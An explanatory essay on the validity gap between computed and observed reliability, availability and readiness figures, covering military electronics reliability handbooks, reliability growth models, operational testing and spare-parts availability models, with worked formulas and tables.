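# How well computed readiness and reliability figures predict what is observed

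## What is a model-derived metric, and why can some never be observed?

A model-derived metric is a figure calculated from a model of a system and its inputs, without measuring the system in operation. Engineers, military planners and regulators use such figures to judge whether equipment will work, whether forces can fight and whether a plant is safe. An observed metric is measured from the system in actual use or in a realistic exercise. People often treat a calculated figure as if it had been observed. The validity gap is the difference between what they take the figure to mean and what they see once observation becomes possible.

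Air forces use both kinds of figure. A commander can find out how many aircraft can fly today by sending someone to count them. The US Air Force calls an aircraft mission capable when it can perform at least one of its core missions, and the mission capable rate is the share of time that a fleet's aircraft meet that standard. The F-35A fighter's rate was 51.5 per cent in 2024, according to *ACC's New Readiness Metric* (Cox, 2026). Even this figure is an average, and it can vary widely with a squadron's circumstances. A squadron can have a rate of 90 per cent while it is deployed and has priority for spare parts, then fall well below 50 per cent once it is home. Air Combat Command, which runs the fighter force, has therefore begun to ask its wings for a whole number of mission capable aircraft, so a wing that needs 150 and finds 100 on the flight line is 50 short.

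Nobody can count the aircraft that will be ready on day ten of a war that has not begun, so planners estimate the number with a model. *Dyna-METRIC Version 4* (Isaacson, Boren and colleagues, 1988) describes one such model, a program from the research institute RAND that computes wartime readiness from logistics resources and policies. On a briefing slide, the computed figure looks the same as a count of actual aircraft, but it is only as good as the planners' assumptions about the war.

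### Reliability, availability and readiness

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. The failure rate, written λ, is the number of failures per unit of operating time. If that rate stays constant, the reliability over a time t is

R = e^(−λt)

and the mean time between failures, or MTBF, is 1/λ. The Chief of Naval Operations' *Operational Availability of Equipments and Weapons Systems* (2003), the US Navy's handbook on the subject, gives the example of a component with 500 failures in a million hours, hence an MTBF of 2,000 hours. It is easy to mistake this for a lifespan. At that failure rate a component has a 95 per cent chance of running 100 hours without failure, and only a 37 per cent chance of reaching 2,000. Nor need any single component have run that long. Ten thousand of them running for 100 hours each also add up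 to a million hours, and such a test would reveal nothing about wear that sets in later.

Availability brings in repair. Operational availability is the share of time that a system is fit for use under real conditions of repair and supply:

operational availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

Average uptime is the MTBF. Average downtime is the mean time to repair plus the mean logistics delay, which is the wait for parts, people and paperwork. In the handbook's example, a system runs 1,000 hours between failures, takes 3 hours to repair and has a logistics delay of 3,000 hours. Its availability is 1,000 / (1,000 + 3 + 3,000), or 0.25, and nearly all of its downtime is logistics delay.

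The formula works with either predicted or recorded hours. Navy engineers enter predictions during design, and the fleet later enters its records. In *Materiel Availability Modeling and Analysis for a Complex Army Weapon System*, Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues describe the same split for a related US Army measure, the share of an entire fleet that is operational. Staff count this share for systems already in service, and analysts simulate it for systems that are not yet in service. One name can therefore cover both a model-derived and an observed metric, so readers of an availability figure need to know whether its hours were predicted or recorded.

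Readiness is the loosest of these terms. For a piece of equipment, the Chief of Naval Operations defines it as the probability that the equipment is working, or could start working on demand, at any point in time under stated conditions. This is close to availability. The meaning is much broader for a military force. *Ready or Not* (Hull, 2026), a book by a former US Marine Corps readiness official, gives the general Department of Defense meaning as the ability of forces to fight and meet the demands of their assigned missions. This requires trained people as well as working equipment.

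### Five obstacles to observation

Some metrics cannot be observed because the system does not exist yet. Anderson and colleagues computed a weapon's availability over a fleet life of 29 years before the Army had fielded the weapon. They assumed, among other things, that every brigade would begin each deployment at 100 per cent readiness.

Other events are too rare for anyone to check their predicted frequency against experience. If analysts compute a core damage frequency of one severe accident in 20,000 years of a reactor's operation, the people who run the reactor will probably not learn during their careers whether the figure was right.

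A test may also be forbidden, or may destroy the item. A state that has renounced nuclear explosions cannot detonate a warhead to see whether it works, and even a successful test flight uses up the missile.

Sometimes the circumstances are hypothetical, as with the aircraft on day ten. Peacetime flying produces real failures and repairs, but at a peacetime tempo, from undamaged bases and with normal deliveries of parts.

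Finally, the quality itself may have no single observable counterpart. Readiness is the clearest example. Hull repeats three questions that the political scientist Richard Betts asked in the 1990s: ready for what, with what, and when? Each set of answers calls for observing something different. Even a war does not settle whether a unit was ready. Hull served in the 1991 Gulf War with a reserve company that had had little time to train together and had taped outdated radios into racks built for newer ones. The usual metrics would have rated it low, but it accomplished its missions. The rating may have been wrong, or the opposition may have been weak, in which case the rating could have been right about a harder war. Hull draws no conclusion from the episode, and it does not support one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews the standard tests for AI systems,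 argues that "safety" has the same difficulty because it is not one concept and many of the harms at issue exist only in relation to competing values.

Some of these obstacles last longer than others. Once the Army fields its weapon, someone can count what happens. Rare events eventually occur in a large enough population. A hypothetical war may become an actual one, though probably not the one in the model. But a quality with no agreed observable counterpart can't be observed, however long we wait, until people decide what would count as evidence of it.

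### What it means for a figure to be right

Psychologists faced this problem early because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the distinctions that other fields have since borrowed. Predictive validity is how well a metric forecasts the later outcome that people use it to judge. To study it, an investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome and computes the correlation. An employer may not care whether applicants can arrange blocks, as long as the block test predicts how well they work. The method requires outcome data, which can be scarce even in large organisations. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a RAND study in which senior US Air Force leaders worried that their readiness system lacked good outcome measures.

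A metric has construct validity if it captures the quality it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl held that investigators must examine construct validity whenever they have no fully adequate criterion to compare the metric with. They imagine a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate with sweating under threat of failure, acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and an older anxiety scale. They do not correlate with social class or ambition, which rules out some rival explanations. No single result is decisive, so confidence in the test comes from the whole pattern matching what a theory of anxiety predicts.

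They also point out that a metric can become more trusted than the criterion first used to justify it. People originally trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter, but today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Similarly, when a computed readiness figure disagrees with a field exercise, the exercise may be the worse measure, though anyone who claims this needs independent grounds for it.

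An observed metric can also lack construct validity. Ryan Stillwell, a former bomber squadron commander, told Cox that a unit whose only goal was to maximise its mission capable aircraft would barely ever fly them. The count of capable aircraft would be accurate, and it would rise while the crews got out of practice. Consistency doesn't guarantee validity either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing for language models, notes that a benchmark can repeatedly produce the same score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

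Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities or rates and the frequencies that follow. Weather forecasting shows it under the best conditions. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) contains a record of daily high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, in which 90 per cent of the actual highs fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's next-day forecast. A forecaster who attached a 90 per cent probability to that band would have been well calibrated. So would someone who simply predicted that tomorrow would be like today and allowed 14°F either way, which means that good calibration is compatible with a vague forecast. The check is easy because every day brings a fresh comparison, a luxury that most of the figures in military logistics or nuclear safety do not have. (Modellers also say that they "calibrate" a model when they fit its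 parameters to measurements. That is a different activity, and a closely fitted model can still give badly calibrated probabilities.)

A model can have high predictive validity and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it predicts availabilities of 90, 80 and 70 per cent for three fleets, and they achieve 60, 50 and 40 per cent. The predictions correlate perfectly with the results, but each is 30 percentage points too high.

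The National Research Council defines verification as determining how accurately a computation solves the model's equations, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents reality, in both cases for a particular quantity of interest. Confirming that 1,000 divided by 4,003 is 0.25 is verification, while finding out whether ships actually wait 3,000 hours for parts is validation. Doing the division correctly doesn't show whether the waiting time is accurate. A model can also be accurate for one quantity and poor for another, so the statement that a model "has been validated" is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity.

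It is also incomplete because a comparison with measurements directly tests only the conditions that the measurements cover. The National Research Council illustrates this with dropped balls. Experimenters time a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball falling from heights of up to 60 metres, fit a simple model of gravity and air resistance, and then want to predict the fall time of a softball from 100 metres. The softball's size and density are within the range of the balls tested, but its surface may differ, and nobody has dropped anything from that height. The Council called how much extra uncertainty to allow for this "an open question". The problem is much worse when peacetime maintenance records are used to forecast a war.

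Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and something outside the model can always affect them. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, thinks that most combat models can never be adequately validated, but he ties the standard to the model's purpose, so a model that fails at prediction may still be adequate for another use. The US Department of Defense (2024) also ties validation to purpose. Its instruction on modelling and simulation defines validation relative to a "specific intended use" and requires approval for each such use.

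Oreskes and colleagues deny that a model can be shown to be true in general, but a standard that judges a model only for its intended use does not require this, so the two positions disagree less than they seem to. That standard still cannot make up for missing data. The Department of Defense makes its intelligence agency the final validation authority for how simulations represent foreign forces, and where no war has supplied observations, the agency's approval is expert judgement. That judgement may be very good, but if the simulation is meant to forecast such a war, nobody has checked it against observations.

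### Forecasts, rankings and weak points

People mainly use a model-derived metric to forecast an absolute value, to rank options, or to find a system's weak points. A metric that works for one of these uses may not work for another, as a purchasing problem in the Navy's handbook shows.

In this invented case, the Navy always needs 148 working systems. System A costs $30 million apiece and $5.5 million a year to run, and its vendor predicts 85 per cent availability. System B costs $28 million apiece and $7 million a year to run, with a predicted availability of 80 per cent. The Chief of Naval Operations has the Navy buy 176 of A or 185 of B. The figure for A is a small error of the kind that verification catches, since 175 would be enough. Over 20 years, the 176 of A cost $24.6 billion and the 185 of B cost $31.1 billion.

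Now suppose that A achieves only 70 per cent in service. The vendor's forecast was badly wrong, since 176 systems would yield about 123 working ones and the Navy needs 148. But the ranking is still correct. Even if the Navy buys enough extra systems to cover the shortage, A remains the cheaper choice until its availability drops to about 67 per cent, provided B performs as promised. If both vendors are optimistic in the same proportion, the error cancels out of the comparison. The ranking is at risk when the error is proportionally larger for one option than for the other, which is a real worry when one is a new design and the other a familiar one.

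The earlier system with an availability of 0.25 illustrates how the formula can be used to find weak points. The handbook shows that raising its MTBF by 30 per cent increases availability to 0.30. With the original MTBF, cutting the logistics delay from 3,000 hours to 1,200 increases availability to 0.45. The Navy concludes that better supply does more than better reliability for a system already in service, but this compares a 30 per cent improvement with an improvement by a factor of two and a half. Multiplying the MTBF by two and a half would also raise availability to 0.45. Which remedy is better depends on what each would cost, which the formula does not include. The calculation does show that repair time hardly matters here, since availability would still be 0.25 if repairs took no time.

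A correct availability figure can also come from wrong inputs. An MTBF of 2,000 hours with a delay of 6,000 hours also gives 0.25. An analyst who had the wrong pair of inputs would see the forecast confirmed in service but misjudge how much a shorter delay would help. Cutting the delay by 1,800 hours raises availability to 0.45 in the original case but only to 0.32 in this one.

Some figures support a conclusion in only one direction. Hodges describes a colleague's defence of JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons work as advertised and the usual mishaps of battle do not occur. Real combat would be harder on a new weapon, so one that does poorly in JANUS is a fair candidate for rejection, but doing well in JANUS is not a reason to buy it.

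## How well do reliability predictions for equipment match test and field results?

The availability formula needs an MTBF, which engineers have to calculate if the equipment has not been built yet. In electronics, they have long used a US military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, or a method derived from it. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2018) dates the handbook to 1961. According to the engineering magazine Electronics Cooling, procurement agencies wanted a standard method because they could not have compared suppliers' predictions if each supplier had used its own failure data.

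These predictions are easier to check than most model-derived metrics because people eventually build and run the equipment, and can then compare the predicted hours with the hours it achieved.

### From a parts list to an MTBF

The handbook contains a base failure rate for each type of part, which its compilers obtained by fitting curves to failure records. The analyst multiplies this rate by factors for the conditions in which the part will work. For a common kind of transistor the formula is

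λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

where λp is the part's predicted failure rate in failures per million hours and λb is the base rate. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to a National Research Council report on defence equipment, identify the other terms as factors for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. The quality factor depends on the grade of the part and on how thoroughly the manufacturer screened it. The environment factor depends on a broad category such as "ground benign" or "ground mobile".

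The analyst then adds up the rates of all the parts. This is correct if the equipment fails whenever any part fails, if the parts fail independently and if every failure rate is constant. The probability that all the parts survive to time t is then

e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × … = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t)

so the equipment behaves like a single part whose failure rate is the sum of the others.

Take a small circuit board with 170 parts. The numbers below are invented, and the power and voltage factors stay at 1.

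| Part | Number | Base rate | Temperature | Quality | Environment | Rate per part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 20 | 0.002 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Resistor | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| Capacitor | 50 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 8.0 |

The board's predicted failure rate is 10 per million hours, which gives an MTBF of 100,000 hours. The capacitors account for 80 per cent of the predicted failures, so a designer who trusted the calculation would try to improve them first.

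The predicted MTBF depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Pandian and colleagues describe quality factors that run from 0.25 for the best parts to 10 for commercial ones, with no standard procedure for choosing between them. Rating every part on this board at 10 instead of 2 would lower the MTBF to 20,000 hours, while rating them all at 0.25 would raise it to 800,000.

This detailed method, called part stress analysis, requires the temperature and electrical load of each part, so engineers use it late in design. Earlier, they use a parts count, which needs only the number of parts, their quality and the environment. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), the last full edition of the handbook, warns that a parts count usually gives a more pessimistic estimate than part stress analysis.

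### Predictions against results

Peter and colleagues list 14 commercial and avionics items with both a predicted and a measured MTBF. The ratio of measured to predicted MTBF runs from 0.54, for an aircraft audio selector, to 12.2, for a yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's side-to-side swing. The ratio was at least two for 12 of the 14 items, and the median ratio was about four. An office workstation had a predicted MTBF of 7,800 hours and a measured one of 92,000.

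(The appendix is careless about these figures. Its prose puts the excess for office computers at three orders of magnitude, but the ratios in its table are 7.5 and 11.8. The prose also has one group of computer equipment falling short of its predictions, where the table has the same equipment exceeding them by a factor of 2 to 5. Pandian and colleagues, who share two authors with the appendix, agree with the table: they report that equipment from Tandem Computers always beat its predictions, by a factor of 1.5 to 5.)

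The cases come from published papers, some of them Pecht's own, and five of the predictions used a telephone-industry version derived from the handbook. Because the cases are not a random sample, they show how large the errors can be but not how large they usually are.

Predictions for military systems erred in the other direction, overstating reliability. Jais, Werner and Das (2013), in *Reliability Predictions*, compared handbook predictions with results. Peter and colleagues report that Jais's team asked agencies across the Department of Defense for their systems' predicted MTBFs and the MTBFs demonstrated in testing and service, then kept only the predictions based purely on the handbook or its descendants. The systems included communications equipment, missile launchers and aviation training systems. The ratio of predicted to demonstrated MTBF ranged from 1.2 to 218, so every system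 did worse than predicted.

Errors of this size would matter less if the predictions still ranked competing products correctly. Some evidence on this comes from 1987, when the US Army tested candidates from nine vendors to choose a supplier for SINCGARS, a family of combat radios. All the candidates were offered as existing products that needed no further development. Peter and colleagues reprint the results from *Comparison of Electronics-Reliability Assessment Approaches* (Cushing, Mortin and colleagues, 1993).

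| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17.1 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39.2 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of hours is about 0.54, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With only nine radios, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in seven. The predictions may therefore have contained some information about the order, but not much. A buyer who chose the radio with the highest prediction would have picked I, the second-best. Someone choosing between D and E would have had no reason to prefer either, although one ran twelve times as long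 between failures as the other.

The predictions also made the radios look far more alike than they were. The highest prediction is less than four times the lowest, while the best radio's observed MTBF is 135 times the worst one's. Nor would a uniform correction have helped. Dividing every prediction by the median error, 3.2, would have left E's figure twelve times too high and F's nearly ten times too low. (Better ways of using past errors to correct a new prediction exist, and they come up later.)

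Jais and colleagues also computed a rank correlation for the systems in their survey. According to Peter and colleagues, it showed that the predictions could not be used to compare systems, which is a harsher conclusion than the radio results alone would justify.

Predictions also differ between handbooks. Electronics Cooling describes a memory board with 70 chips for which handbook predictions ranged from 700 to 4,240,460 failures per billion hours. These rates correspond to MTBFs of about 163 years and about ten days. An engineer with no field data could not have known which, if either, was close to the truth.

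### Why the predictions miss

Jais and colleagues mainly blame a database that cannot be updated as fast as the electronics industry changes, a calculation that covers only a small part of a system's failures, and the use of simple rules instead of engineering principles. Peter and colleagues list the assumption of constant failure rates first.

The obsolete data is the most obvious of these. Engineers last revised the handbook in 1995, when the features on a typical chip measured about 500 nanometres. By the time of the appendix, commercial chips had features of 22 nanometres. Several kinds of part that are now common did not exist in 1995, so analysts have to use the closest match in the handbook. Earlier editions had the same problem. When engineers extended one edition's formula to memory chips with 16 times the capacity it was written for, they got a predicted MTBF of 13 seconds. Pandian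 and colleagues note that one factor for memory chips fell to a twentieth of its value from one edition to the next.

Predictions based on old data are usually too pessimistic because parts have since improved. This would explain why most of the commercial and avionics items were more reliable than predicted, but it makes the Army's results harder to understand.

Failures that no part causes help explain those results. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys of electronic systems in which parts caused only 22 and 16 per cent of failures. Much of the rest came from design, manufacturing, software and management. If an analyst predicted part failures perfectly and they made up 22 per cent of all failures, the predicted MTBF would still be about 4.5 times too high. The circuit board with a predicted MTBF of 100,000 hours would achieve 22,000. With parts at 16 per cent, the prediction would be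 more than six times too high.

Predictions that add up the failure rates of parts leave out failures with other causes, and this omission has become more serious as parts have improved. In 1971, parts still caused about half of the failures in certain avionics systems. By 1990, in avionics that had been in service for two to eight years, their share was almost negligible. Electronics Cooling gives an example from Westinghouse of a failure that these predictions leave out. The insulation on a wire inside an amplifier rubbed off against the package as the unit heated and cooled, and the amplifier shorted.

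So the handbook tends to predict too many failures from parts and too few from everything else. The first error may be larger in a simple, mature box and the second in a new command system full of software and interfaces, which would fit both sets of results. Another possible explanation is that contractors bidding for work have a reason to choose favourable factors. Even leaving out failures from other causes gives an error of only a factor of about five, far less than 218.

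Assuming a constant failure rate is another source of error. Reliability engineers borrowed the assumption in the 1950s from actuarial studies of mortality, largely because it makes the arithmetic easy. Test data from the early 1960s already showed failure rates that fell over time, as defective units failed early and left the better ones running. Defenders of the constant rate dismissed such results as anomalies, and in the 1980s one of them alleged, without supporting analysis, that contrary data had been manipulated. Later methods partly allowed for the falling rate. The telephone industry's method, for example, has a "first-year multiplier" that raises the expected number of failures in a part's first year. The rate can also rise again as parts wear out.

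A constant rate can be right on average over the whole period the data covers. It then underestimates failures in a fleet of new equipment and overestimates them in a settled one, which is bad for anyone planning the first year of spares. But this alone seems unlikely to make a prediction wrong by a factor of 100.

The temperature factor can do more damage. It usually follows the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use for the effect of heat on reaction rates:

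πT ∝ exp[−(E/k)(1/T − 1/298)]

Here T is the part's temperature in kelvins, 298 is room temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, which expresses how sensitive a failure mechanism is to heat. Pandian and colleagues list published activation energies for the gradual breakdown of a chip's insulating layer. Most range from 0.3 to 1.0 electronvolts, and one is 2. At 70°C, an activation energy of 0.3 makes a chip's failure rate about 5 times what it is at room temperature, while 1.0 makes it about 165 times. The handbook does not separate the mechanisms, so the analyst cannot tell which value applies.

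The handbook also treats steady temperature as the main stress, although repeated heating and cooling, vibration and bending cause many failures. Electronics Cooling reports that designers of the F-22 fighter and the Comanche helicopter followed allocations based on the handbook and limited chip temperatures to 60°C and 65°C. To meet its limit, the Comanche at one time needed cooling temperatures as low as −40°C, and the temperature swings left standing water in the electronics and introduced new failure mechanisms.

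The quality factor also affects how well predictions match field data. Pandian and colleagues describe how an engineer at Northrop Grumman compared the handbook's predictions with failure data from 300,000 operating hours of an airborne radar. The prediction for the radar's plastic-encased parts was either too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the quality factor. *MTBF*, a paper on the trade site Reliabilityweb, describes similar work on three circuit cards. A quality factor of 2 best matched the field data for two of the cards, and a factor of 3 for the other, but the analysts could identify the best factor only after the field data had come in.

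Part of the gap between predicted and observed reliability may come from how observed failures are counted. Technicians often remove a unit, retest it and find nothing wrong, and whether the removal counts as a failure depends on how records are kept. *MTBF* adds that a fault that counts as a failure on an aircraft may not count as one on a ship. Two honest analysts could therefore report different field MTBFs for the same equipment.

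### The handbook's defenders and its survival

Morris, a proponent of the handbook, wrote in 1990 that it "is not intended to predict field reliability" and does not do so very well in absolute terms. The first point agrees with the Department of Defense's stated purpose for the handbook, which is to estimate "inherent reliability", meaning the reliability of a mature design, and to provide a common basis for comparing competing designs. Someone who holds this view can argue that field MTBF is the wrong test, because it includes software crashes, clumsy repairs and design faults not yet corrected.

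This is a fair reply to many of the ratios above, but it justifies using predictions only to rank designs, not to forecast absolute values. The SINCGARS test compared competing designs, so it was a test of ranking. Immaturity is also a weak explanation for the SINCGARS results, since the vendors were offering finished products. The reply also matters little for how people use the predictions. A logistics planner deciding how many spares to buy needs to know how many failures will occur, whatever their cause. If the predicted MTBF is five times too high, the planner will order a fifth of the spares needed.

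The critics have a stake in the dispute. Peter, Das and Pecht work at a University of Maryland centre that develops a rival method, physics of failure. Das also co-wrote the Army survey, Pecht sat on the National Research Council panel, and the paper with the radio data had an author from the same centre. This is a reason for caution about which cases the critics chose to collect, and about their conclusion that the prediction method they criticize can't be fixed. It doesn't make the hours in the SINCGARS table wrong, because those come from an Army test.

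Official support for the handbook has been weak for 30 years. Its last revision, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), is marked on the front as for guidance only and not to be cited as a requirement. In March 1996 the Army barred it from requests for proposals as unreliable and misleading. General Motors also forbade its use that year. Rolfe, Brown and Nash reported in *Defense Electronics Product Reliability Requirements* (1997) that the Department of Defense planned to cancel the handbook as soon as a non-government replacement became available.

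Engineers kept using the handbook anyway. In a 2008 survey by a Navy centre that hoped to produce a new edition, 80 per cent of respondents still used it. Jais and colleagues attributed its survival to familiarity with a single tool that serves every job and requires no further analysis or engineering expertise. In 2015 Peter and colleagues were still asking the department to cancel it. An undated entry in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue, for NPFC's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), lists the handbook as active.

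Its descendants use newer data. According to Pandian and colleagues, the telephone industry's Telcordia SR-332 was last updated in 2016 and 217Plus in 2015. 217Plus adjusts the sum of part failure rates for the quality of a company's design and manufacturing processes. FIDES, a French method first released in 2004, also takes account of how a company develops and maintains its products. *MTBF* summarises a comparison in which FIDES came closest to the field failure rate for two of three circuit assemblies, and another descendant came closest for the third. Using a newer method probably helps, but three assemblies are too few to tell how much.

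### Physics of failure

In a physics-of-failure analysis, an engineer identifies the mechanisms by which a particular product could fail and the places where they could act, then works out the stresses at each place from the product's materials, shape and expected use. A model of each mechanism converts those stresses into a time to failure. For a solder joint, the engineer would estimate the strain from each cycle of heating and cooling, and then the number of cycles the solder can survive. The mechanism with the shortest time to failure determines the life of the product, so the engineer knows what to redesign if that life is too short.

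The Army's radios and the Westinghouse amplifier suggest why this approach appeals to critics of the handbook. A designer can tell from an MTBF of 51 hours that something is wrong, and a list of failure mechanisms would help to find the cause. Electronics Cooling points out that civil engineers have worked this way for decades, because they usually build only one copy of a bridge and it has to stand up the first time.

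The method has serious limits, though, for forecasting the reliability of a whole system, and Peter and colleagues acknowledge several of them. Its results are uncertain, and engineers need accelerated tests to calibrate the models. It is hard to combine several stresses in one model, and harder to combine many failure mechanisms into a figure for a complex system, especially when one event can trigger several failures. The engineer also has to know how people will use the product, which is often unknown at the design stage. Some of the necessary data is secret. Once chips had become too complex for the handbook's formulas based on transistor counts, researchers developed models that required each manufacturer's defect density and production yield, but the handbook's editors could not adopt them because companies would not readily disclose those figures. Models of physical failures such as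 solder fatigue also cannot predict software failures.

The evidence is also lopsided, because Peter and colleagues give many tables comparing handbook predictions with field results but none for physics of failure. Pandian and colleagues mention a US military project in which combining physics models with monitoring improved estimates of the condition of a deliberately cracked H-60 helicopter gear. That is encouraging for maintenance, but monitoring a single gear with a known flaw is much easier than predicting the MTBF of a radio from its drawings. Physics of failure may well be the better way to design equipment, but it is still unclear whether it predicts field reliability better than the handbook does.

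Jais and colleagues recommend a less ambitious approach early in a programme. Developers would start with expert judgement, past tests and the records of comparable systems. They would then use a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a system failure, to decide where to direct further testing.

### Projecting growth during development

Once a prototype exists, engineers can test it, find out why it fails and correct the design. Its reliability should then improve, and a reliability growth model projects the improvement. The best-known is the Crow-AMSAA model, which Larry Crow developed in the 1970s at the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. It assumes that the expected number of failures by cumulative test time t follows a power law:

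N(t) = λt^β

In this formula λ is only a scale parameter, and not a constant failure rate as in the handbook. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, and the current MTBF is its inverse:

failure rate = λβt^(β−1)

MTBF = 1 / (λβt^(β−1))

If β is less than 1, failures become rarer as testing goes on and reliability is growing. If β equals 1 the failure rate is constant, and if β is greater than 1 the system is getting worse. When a test ends at time T after n failures, at times t₁ to tₙ, the standard estimates are

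β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

λ = n / T^β

Failures early in the test make the sum of the logarithms large and β small, as expected for an improving system.

Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.5, with time in hours. Engineers would expect 10 failures by hour 100, 20 by hour 400 and 40 by hour 1,600. The average time between failures over the whole test is 40 hours, but the current MTBF at hour 1,600 is 80 hours, because many of the failures came from faults that the engineers have since corrected. The model is useful mainly because it estimates the reliability of the current design, which a simple average would understate.

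The model also projects how much more testing the system needs. MTBF grows in proportion to t^(1−β), so if β is 0.5, doubling MTBF from 80 to 160 hours requires four times as much testing, or 6,400 hours in total. If β is 0.7, it requires about ten times as much. Small errors in β can therefore change the projection considerably. If the true value from hour 1,600 onwards were 0.7, the system would have an MTBF of about 121 hours at hour 6,400 instead of the projected 160.

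Equipment becomes more reliable during testing only if engineers correct the causes of failure. The reliability growth formula contains no information about whether they found a cause or whether their correction worked, so a projection assumes that they will keep succeeding at the same pace. Fries, Cherry and colleagues (2015), in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"*, add that the models assume constant test conditions throughout a period of growth, but conditions in military testing don't always stay the same. If testers move from a harsh trial to a gentle one, failures become rarer and the curve shows growth even though engineers haven't improved the equipment.

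### From development tests to operational tests

The US Department of Defense tests a new system in two stages. During development testing, engineers look for faults and track the system's reliability against intermediate targets. During operational testing, which follows, typical military users and maintainers work with the system under realistic conditions. Both stages produce observed reliability figures, but conditions in development testing may differ from those in service, so the development figure is still a forecast of reliability in the field.

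Fries and colleagues report that between 2006 and 2011 the Pentagon's operational test office reported to Congress on 52 major systems, half of which failed to meet their reliability thresholds. A threshold is a requirement, so a system can miss it even if its engineers predicted its reliability correctly. In fact, the panel found that operational shortfalls could generally be traced to shortfalls in the earliest stages of development testing.

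The Army's Rifleman Radio was required to run 477 hours between failures of an essential function, but it achieved 277 hours in development tests. The Army began the operational test before finishing development testing, and the radio achieved 161 hours in that test, according to the test office, DOT&E, in its report for fiscal year 2012. If we assume a constant failure rate, a radio that met the requirement would have had a 95 per cent chance of completing a 24-hour patrol without an essential failure. The chance would have been 92 per cent at the failure rate in development tests and 86 per cent at the rate in the operational test.

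The development figure was too high by a factor of 1.7, a smaller error than most users of the handbook can expect. It was still low enough to show that the radio was not ready for the operational test, and DOT&E called the result predictable. The Army later sent another radio, the Manpack, to its operational test even though development tests had found that it fell short of its reliability requirements and was unsatisfactory when it used the SINCGARS signal. Misleading predictions therefore don't explain either decision to go ahead with testing.

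Fries and colleagues think the military relies too much on this sequence. Commercial firms try to design reliability in from the start. The Department of Defense has tended to accept low initial reliability and hope to raise it through long, expensive system tests, a strategy the panel considers mostly unsuccessful. The panel wants reliability requirements in the contract, more attention to reliability early in design, and growth models used only where the testing fits the models' assumptions.

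Incentives help to explain why the pattern lasted. A commercial manufacturer that sells an unreliable product pays for it in warranty claims and lost sales. In defence, the government carries most of that risk because it commits to large purchases before deficiencies become evident. All 52 systems that the test office reported on went into full-rate production, including the half that had missed their thresholds.

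## How is aircraft availability predicted from spare parts, and did the predictions hold?

When a part fails on an aircraft in service, the aircraft can soon fly again if a spare is in stock. Otherwise it waits until someone repairs a broken unit or delivers another, which can take weeks. Air forces therefore use models to predict how many aircraft will be fit to fly, based on failure rates, repair times and stocks of spares.

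Analysts have compared these models with the shortage records of a fighter wing, a 30-day exercise and, less directly, the 1991 Gulf War.

### From failures to grounded aircraft

METRIC, the Multi-Echelon Technique for Recoverable Item Control, is a RAND model from the 1960s. Recoverable items are parts that the Air Force repairs and reuses, such as radar units, and the echelons are the levels at which it repairs them, such as the base and the depot. The calculation starts with the pipeline, which is the number of units of a part that are in repair or in transit at a given moment. On average,

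mean pipeline = demand rate × average time to repair or replace a unit

If a squadron needs 0.3 replacement radar units a day and a broken unit takes 10 days to come back, the pipeline holds 3 units on average.

The number on any particular day varies around this mean. The model gives it a Poisson distribution, which describes a count of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. With a mean of m, the probability of finding exactly x units in the pipeline is

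P(x) = e^(−m) m^x / x!

A stock of s spares covers the first s units in the pipeline. Each unit beyond that is a backorder, an unfilled demand that leaves a hole in some aircraft. The average number of these is

expected backorders = P(s+1) + 2P(s+2) + 3P(s+3) + …

With a mean pipeline of 3 and a stock of 4, expected backorders are 0.32. If repairs actually take 20 days, the true mean is 6 and expected backorders are 2.23. Doubling the pipeline increases backorders sevenfold because a stock of 4 covers most fluctuations around a mean of 3 but is usually too small when the mean is 6.

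To get from backorders to aircraft, take a squadron of 24 aircraft with 20 different parts like this one, each aircraft carrying one of each. The chance that an aircraft has all 20 is

(1 − 0.32/24)^20 = 0.765

so about 18 of the 24 can fly. If the true pipelines are twice as large, the same formula gives 0.14, and only three or four can fly.

This assumes that every aircraft waits for its own parts. In practice mechanics cannibalise, taking a working part from one grounded aircraft to repair another. With full cannibalisation they collect the holes in as few aircraft as possible, and the number grounded is then the largest number of backorders for any single part. No more than k aircraft are down if all 20 pipelines contain at most 4 + k units:

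P(grounded ≤ k) = [P(pipeline ≤ 4 + k)]^20

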